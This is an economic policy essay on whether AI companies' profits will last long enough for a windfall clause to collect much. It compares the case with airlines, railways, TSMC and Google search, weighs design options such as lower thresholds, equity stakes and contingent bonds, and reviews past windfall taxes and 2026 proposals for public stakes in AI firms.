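Low profits can last as long as high ones, as they have for airlines. Narayanan and Kapur put airlines' typical net margins at 2% to 4%, often less than investors could have earned elsewhere. The International Air Transport Association, the industry's trade body, forecast a margin of 3.7% for 2025, a relatively good year. An airline buys its planes long before it knows how many people will want to fly, and an empty seat is worth nothing once the plane has left. AI developers with computing contracts they cannot cancel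 are in a similar position, since they cannot store unused computing power either.

### Whether regulation held the profits down

Mihir Kshirsagar, a co-author of *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* and Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, explains this history differently. Narayanan and Kapur report Kshirsagar's view that government regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecoms companies did not keep more of the value they created. If that is right, these industries are poor evidence that competition would remove the profits of a lightly regulated AI company.

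Electricity fits this explanation best. Many power companies had a local monopoly and could have charged much more, but regulators set their prices to allow an ordinary return. The American telephone monopoly AT&T worked under similar limits until its break-up in 1984.

Price controls explain little of the wave of American railway bankruptcies in the 1890s. Some states capped railway rates in the 1870s, but the federal regulator gained firm power to set maximum rates only in 1906. Price controls also explain little of the fibre crash, because companies that sold long-distance capacity were largely free to set their own prices and still cut them. In aviation, American regulators set fares and kept new airlines out until 1978, and margins stayed thin after that protection ended.

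Kshirsagar's explanation therefore seems right for industries in which one company controlled the only wire into a building, and weaker for those in which several companies had built more capacity than customers needed. AI today looks more like the second kind. If one developer pulled far ahead, electricity would become the better comparison, and the trust's income would depend on how long governments let the developer set its own prices. Profits could be very large before governments limited those prices, because passing laws and defending them in court usually takes years.

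### Software, cloud computing and advanced chips

Unlike the railways, enterprise software companies have made lasting profits. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: another copy costs almost nothing to make, customers find it hard to switch, and a program can earn money for decades after the company has paid to write it. The first and third reasons apply much less to AI, because every answer uses computing power and a model loses much of its value within a year or two.

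Software companies have also been less profitable than their long record of gross margins above 75% suggests. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had a gross margin of 75% but an operating margin of less than 2% in its 2020 financial year. It spent almost half of its revenue on sales and marketing, so much of the apparent profit went on competing for new customers.

Cloud computing is a stronger case because its profits remain after such costs. In 2024, eighteen years after it opened, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on revenue of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37%. It had competed with Microsoft and Google for much of that time. This supports Amodei's expectation that a few suppliers can keep healthy margins for a long time, although lock-in probably explains part of the cloud companies' success.

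TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, is the closest parallel to a frontier AI developer that stays ahead. Each generation of chips needs more expensive factories and more accumulated skill than the last, and rivals have stopped trying to keep up, including GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing its most advanced process in 2018. Customers also design their chips around TSMC's process and would have to redesign them to switch manufacturers. TSMC's gross margin was about 50% in 2014 and 56% in 2024, so a decade of rapid technical change did not reduce it.

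TSMC had to renew its lead with every generation of chips, as Amodei expects AI companies to do with their models, but its chips are much harder to copy than AI models. A rival needs factories, specialised machines and years of practice to reach the same quality, while open-weight developers have followed leading AI models within months. Even TSMC's operating profit in 2024, about $41 billion, was less than half the profit at which a company would start to owe money to a windfall trust.

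### Google's long lead in search

Google has earned high profits from its search engine for longer than most technology products stay in use. It handled 80% of general searches in the United States by 2009 and almost 90% by 2020, according to federal judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling in the government's antitrust case. Google's operating margin was 35% in 2009, and its parent company, Alphabet, had a margin of 32% in 2024. Annual operating profit grew from $8 billion to $112 billion over the same period.

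Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but found that it had also illegally protected its monopoly. Google paid Apple, phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, spending $26.3 billion in 2021 alone. Users could switch in seconds, but few did. The defaults also gave Google more data than its rivals could match. It received nine times as many queries as all its competitors combined and used them to improve its results.

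The payments suggest that competition shouldn't be judged only by how easily customers can switch. Few products are easier to replace than a search engine, yet Google stayed dominant because most people use whatever their device offers. An AI company could try to buy the same position on phones and in office software. Large business customers would be harder to keep this way, since they compare suppliers carefully and have a lot of money at stake. The advantage from user data may also be smaller in AI than in search, as Goldstein and Salib argue.

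Google's history suggests that a persistence rate of 1 or more can last fifteen years, though even Alphabet's 2024 operating profit was only about a tenth of the amount needed to reach the clause's 20% rate.

The US government sued Google over search in 2020, when the company had already held at least 80% of the market for more than a decade. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from exclusive deals and ordered it to share some data with rivals, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He was reluctant to go further partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

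## Designing the clause for profits that are brief, shared or held elsewhere

Even a monopoly as durable as Google's in search can earn too little to owe a windfall trust much. A trust could also collect little from AI if competition removed the profits within a few years, if several companies shared them, or if most of the money went to chipmakers and firms that use AI. Writing the clause differently could raise more in each case, but it would usually cost signatories more, and companies are free to refuse to sign.

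### Lower thresholds for brief profits

The simplest remedy for brief profits is to apply the 20% rate above a lower threshold, such as 0.1% of GWP ($120 billion in a $120 trillion economy). A company whose profits started at $2.4 trillion and halved every year would then owe $810 billion in total, three times what it would owe under the illustrative function. In the fourth year, when its profit was $300 billion, it would owe $36 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

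This makes the promise much more expensive. A company with a one-in-five chance of earning $500 billion a year would owe an expected $0.8 billion a year under the original function and $15 billion under the new one. Its directors would find it harder to persuade a Delaware court that the promise had cost almost nothing when they made it. Nvidia would owe about $38 billion a year at its current rate of profit, so it would be unlikely to agree to the clause voluntarily.

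O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies more likely to earn a windfall should promise a smaller share of it. That would even out the expected cost of signing across companies, but the trust would get the smallest share from the companies most likely to pay.

### Taking shares early

A trust could instead own part of the company. A 5% shareholder receives 5% of whatever the company pays out, even if the year's profit is small or many rivals share the market. The table compares such a stake with the two versions of the clause. Its figures are calculated as if companies paid out all their profit and there were no tax or growth in GWP.

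| Profits | Illustrative function | 20% rate from 0.1% of GWP | 5% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 trillion, halving every year | $269 billion | $810 billion | $240 billion |
| $2.4 trillion a year for 20 years | $5.0 trillion | $9.1 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Three companies with $0.8 trillion a year each for 20 years | $408 billion | $8.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| $140 billion a year for 20 years | $4 billion | $80 billion | $140 billion |

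Shares bring in less than the illustrative function when one company earns a huge profit, but far more when several companies split that profit or when profits are large but not huge. The trust can also sell its shares before the profits arrive, if investors expect those profits. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by the following May the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

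The drawback is the cost on the day of signing. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $87 billion at the end of its first day of trading, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues' imaginary company could sign a windfall clause at an expected cost of $649 million. They raise the same problem with a proposed Sovereign Automation Fund, which would hold shares in AI companies and give everyone votes and dividends. If the fund had to buy its shares, it would need an enormous amount of money. Many companies also have "poison pill" rules, which dilute the holding of an unwanted buyer who acquires more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the shares. One advantage of the fund is that it would get companies used to sharing their profits before those profits became very large.

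### Triggers based on market value

A clause could also base what a company owes on its market value. Market value reflects the profits investors expect in later years, so a trust could collect before competition had removed them. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach especially promising, because managers can't easily push the share price down without upsetting shareholders. However, a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

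That could be awkward for a company like Anthropic. Suppose signatories paid 1% a year of any market value above 1% of GWP. At $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would owe $5.5 billion, more than half its annualized third-quarter adjusted operating profit. By 4 December its value had risen to about $2.2 trillion, so it would owe $10 billion, which is all of that profit. Without the adjustments, it made an operating loss that quarter. Anthropic could pay in new shares instead, which would pass the cost to existing shareholders and spare the cash it needs for research.

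Contingent convertible bonds would postpone the cost. The company would give bonds to the trust that convert into shares only if profits or market value pass a set level. If the company has 900 million shares and the bonds convert into 100 million new ones, the trust will own 10% of the company and every other shareholder's stake will shrink by a tenth.

If the bonds convert after the first year in which profit exceeds 1% of GWP, the trust misses that year's profit, which matters more when profits are brief. If profits start at $2.4 trillion and halve every year, the trust's tenth of the remaining profits is $240 billion. If they fall by a fifth each year instead (a persistence rate of 0.8), it is $960 billion. If a rival wiped out the profits during the first year, the trust would own a tenth of a company with little left to distribute. A trigger based on market value would usually come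 earlier, because investors bid up the shares when they see the profits coming.

Payment in shares might also reassure investors who would otherwise prefer companies that haven't made such a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could offer new investors preferred shares, which would entitle them to part of the windfall before the trust receives anything. But a company that raised enough money this way could leave the trust with very little.

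### Caps on investors' returns, and the end of OpenAI's

A company can also cap each investor's total return and give away the rest. OpenAI adopted such a cap in 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

A cap of this kind counts returns over the company's whole life, so a company gains nothing by spreading its profits over more years. But the public receives nothing until investors have reached the cap, which can be very high. Suppose investors put in $10 billion and may take out up to $1 trillion. If the company eventually distributes $3 trillion, the nonprofit receives $2 trillion, but if competition ends the profits after the company has distributed $500 billion, the nonprofit receives nothing.

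OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. In the example, a 26% stake would pay the foundation $780 billion if distributions totaled $3 trillion and $130 billion if they totaled $500 billion. The foundation therefore gave up most of an extreme windfall in exchange for a share of more ordinary profits. In this example, it comes out ahead if total distributions stay below about $1.35 trillion.

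The foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This restores some of its claim on very large gains, but a windfall that came and went before 2040 would not add any shares.

### A threshold on combined profit

When several companies share the profits, a clause could apply its brackets to their combined profits and divide the amount owed in proportion to what each earned. Three signatories with $0.8 trillion each would then owe $250.8 billion in total, the same as one company with $2.4 trillion. Each would pay $83.6 billion, compared with $6.8 billion if assessed separately.

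Each signatory's bill would then depend on its rivals' profits. A company that earned $100 billion while two others earned $1.15 trillion each would owe $10.5 billion, compared with nothing under the original function. Companies could also hurt their rivals by earning more. If one of three equal signatories earned an extra dollar, the total bill would rise by 20 cents. That company would pay about 14 cents of the increase, and its two rivals would pay the other six between them.

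Companies outside the agreement are a bigger difficulty. If their profits count towards the threshold, signatories pay more because of competitors that pay nothing. If their profits don't count, each company has a strong reason to stay out and let the others sign. A combined threshold would probably work only if all the leading companies agreed to it at once. Competition authorities might object to such an agreement between rivals, particularly if it required them to exchange financial information.

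A windfall clause cannot recover profits that competition has already removed, however low its threshold. In the earlier Cournot example, three companies together earned about half as much above their running costs as a monopolist would. Customers received part of the difference through lower prices, and a clause cannot collect it from them.

### Profits held by chipmakers and users of AI

The clause is already open to firms that use AI and could easily include chipmakers, but persuading chipmakers to sign would be harder. Nvidia already earns more than the lowest threshold, so its directors could not describe the payments as a remote possibility.

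A windfall clause would be hard to apply to the firms that use AI, mainly because there are so many of them. If 2,400 firms each earned an extra $1 billion a year from AI, together they would gain as much as a single monopolist with a $2.4 trillion windfall, but none would come close to owing anything under the clause. A tax on all corporate profits would cover these firms. At the US federal rate of 21%, it would raise about $504 billion a year, twice what the monopolist would owe a trust, but only if the firms paid tax on the whole gain.

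Elected governments can also claim more legitimacy than a private trust and have more power to make companies pay. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxes that serve the clause's aims, but expect a government to spend most of the money on its own citizens. The countries that host AI companies are already rich, so people elsewhere might receive little. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace payments under the clause, so that signatories don't pay twice. An independent body could decide whether a particular tax qualifies.

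### How a signatory could escape

A company could avoid much of the bill by changing when it books its profit. Suppose its profits start at $2.4 trillion and halve every year. If it books $100 billion of first-year profit in the third year, without delaying the cash, it pays $1 billion on that sum instead of $20 billion. If the windfall lasted 20 years, the $100 billion would still be in the 20% band two years later. The company would gain only from paying later, which is worth about $3.5 billion at a 10% discount rate, less than a fifth of what it saves in the short windfall.

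Spending is another way to reduce reported profit. A developer in the 20% band could buy an extra $100 billion of computing power, record it as a research cost and cut what it owes under the clause by $20 billion. An auditor would struggle to distinguish wasteful training runs from useful ones. The company would still bear $80 billion of the cost, so it would not train a model it thought worthless, but it might well train one of doubtful value.

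A clause could discourage these tactics by assessing several years together. A simple five-year average would be a poor choice, because it would bring the company's profit in this example below the 1% threshold and cut its total bill from $269 billion to about $40 billion. A 20% charge on everything the company earned over five years beyond 1% of one year's GWP would raise $690 billion, but it would also apply to companies with steady profits of only $300 billion a year.

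The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020 that no contract could easily withstand a company's incentive to escape it. If a company earned $11 trillion in a year, he reasoned, it would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause might have $10 million to spend, a millionth as much.

Leike looked for legal battles in which one side had outspent the other by nearly as much. In the American tobacco settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. At a ratio of a million to one, the companies would have had about $8,000 for lawyers. McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two activists who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. He concluded that no court system has shown it could enforce a contract when one side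 can outspend the other a million to one.

Leike's $10 trillion matches what a company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling. In a $120 trillion economy, the same company would owe about $2 trillion under O'Keefe and colleagues' function. A company should also spend only on what improves its chances of escaping the bill. If an extra team of lawyers raised the chance of escaping a $250 billion bill by one percentage point, that team would be worth at most $2.5 billion, and the thousandth team would probably add almost nothing.

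The tobacco case also suggests that a trust need not be limited to its drafting budget when it goes to court. Lawyers worked for the states in return for a share of the winnings, and a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars would attract similar offers. But money raised later could not fix a badly worded contract, so Leike's argument applies most strongly to loopholes that the company finds after signing.

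O'Keefe and colleagues propose several safeguards. The signatory could agree to pay the trust's legal fees and give it access to any AI system that might help the company win in court. The contract could name courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcement. A trust that owned shares in the company would also have a shareholder's rights, and the directors would owe it the same duties they owe other shareholders. American courts often enforce a pledge to a charity even when the charity gave nothing in return, but California and New York require the charity or someone else to have acted on the pledge, for instance by setting up a fund to receive the money.

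But courts are slow, and delay helps a company most when its windfall is short. Suppose a dispute lasts five years. A company whose profits start at $2.4 trillion and halve every year would owe about $269 billion by the end of the dispute but have only $150 billion of profit still to come. If it had already distributed or spent its earlier profits, the trust could win and still not collect the full amount. A company with a 20-year monopoly would owe $1.25 trillion after five years and could pay that from about six months of profit.

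Under Delaware law, companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities. But a company that disputed the bill might argue that it owed nothing, or record only a small liability. A clause could instead require signatories to put contested payments into a separate account until the court ruled. Companies would dislike this because they would lose the use of the money during the case, even if they won.

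### What past windfall taxes raised

Governments have taxed windfalls many times, and the taxes often raised far less than they expected. In 1980 the United States introduced a tax on domestic crude oil after prices soared. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2006 that the tax had raised about $80 billion before its repeal in 1988, compared with a forecast of $393 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the government's net gain was about $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $175 billion.

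Falling prices explain most of the shortfall. The tax took a share of the difference between the selling price of a barrel and a base price. With a base of $15 and a rate of 70%, the tax on a barrel that sold for $35 would be $14. At $20 it would be $3.50, and below $15 it would be zero. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s, though forecasters had expected them to keep rising, and after they collapsed in 1986 the tax raised almost nothing.

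Companies also produced less oil, a reduction the Congressional Research Service estimated at 1.2% to 8% of domestic output. Even if output had been 8% higher and taxed at the same average rate, the government would have raised only about $6 billion more.

Spain's levy on large energy companies also raised less than expected. It took 1.2% of their domestic sales in 2022 and 2023, excluding regulated business. The government expected about €2 billion a year but received €1.6 billion for 2022 and €1.2 billion for 2023. Receipts fell in the second year as energy prices fell. But prices were exceptionally high in 2022, and companies can't easily hide their sales, so the first shortfall is more likely due to exemptions or an optimistic forecast.

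Avoidance was a much larger problem in Italy. In 2022 the government imposed a 25% levy on the increase in energy companies' margins and expected more than €10 billion. By the first deadline it had received less than €1 billion of the roughly €4 billion due. The levy covered months that had already passed, so later price changes could not have reduced the bill. Many companies withheld payment and challenged the levy, partly because it used sales tax records as a measure of profit. Italy's constitutional court partly agreed with them in 2024.

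A windfall clause has the same weakness as the American tax, since payments fall much faster than profits. An AI company can also influence when its profits appear, whereas no American oil producer could choose the world oil price.

### Public stakes proposed in 2026

American politicians and AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing whether companies should hand over shares instead of paying taxes on profit. Under the largest proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, companies would pay a one-time tax equal to 50% of their shares. Sanders has stressed that this is not a tax on profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and that companies with other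 lines of business would have to separate their AI operations.

The shares would go into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. The government could spend 5% of the shares' average value each year, or $350 billion, enough to give every American a little over $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that it thought harmful to the public.

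The annual payments would depend on how long AI profits last, though the tax would not. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects dividends to pay for the 5%. If the public owned half of each company, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to all their shareholders, more than twice Nvidia's annual operating income. Technology companies usually pay out about 0.5% (Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). At that rate, each American would get about $100.

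Brief profits would make this worse. Suppose a developer earns a great deal for five years, spends it all on training new models and then loses its lead. An ordinary shareholder could have sold in the third year, but the public fund would still hold its shares after they had lost most of their value, and it might never have received a dividend. According to Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose article Sanders cited in support of the tax, suggest that such a fund could borrow against its shares. That would raise cash sooner but leave the fund in debt if the profits ended.

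In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a much smaller "public wealth fund" that could pay citizens directly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying out 5% of that sum each year would give each American about $6 a year.

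Alaska's fund is a good model for temporary profits because it turns income from a resource that will run out into a broad set of investments. An AI fund would work the same way only if it sold its AI shares and bought other assets, because a fund that kept the shares would depend on the companies' profits continuing. Selling 5% of Anthropic at its first-day value would bring in $87 billion at once, however long the company's profits lasted.

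President Trump has discussed AI companies voluntarily giving the government stakes, without saying whether the government would keep them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* industry estimates that the stakes would be 1% to 5%. She notes that a small gift of shares before OpenAI's planned stock market debut would cost the company relatively little and could earn it political goodwill. The government might need permission from Congress to hold the shares, and nobody had decided who would run the fund or how it would vote its shares.

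None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Trump told *Time* in October that he "might" seek stakes in AI companies. Cameron cites a report that Altman had privately rejected the idea of giving the government shares. Nolan cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company was not discussing a stake with the administration in June.

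A government that owns AI shares has a reason to protect their value. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that officials deciding whether to restrict an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The Windfall Trust warns that a government with a stake in OpenAI but not in its competitors might shield OpenAI from competition. Public ownership intended to share a monopoly's profits could therefore make the monopoly last longer.

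Sanders's plan has the opposite problem, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI companies down. If the commission used its votes to do that, the shares would probably fall in value, reducing the annual payments. Cameron argues that the government can either keep its shares for influence or sell them for money. That fits developers that reinvest everything they earn, but a profitable company could pay dividends while the public kept its votes.

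The proposals would also do nothing for people outside the United States. Investors might fear that a government that had once taken half of a company's shares would do so again, and the Windfall Trust thinks some would leave before it could. A new developer might then struggle to raise money, which would protect the existing companies from competition.

Tying public payments to AI share prices could hurt people most if AI replaces many workers but competition removes AI companies' profits. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government could not lose money on shares it had not paid for, but a 50% fall in their price would eventually cut the $1,000 payment to $500. People who had lost their jobs would receive less just when AI was becoming cheaper for employers to use. The Windfall Trust suggests holding a wider range of shares, so that the public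 would also own part of the chipmakers and the firms that use AI. Even a fund that owned part of every listed company would miss the gains that reached customers through lower prices.
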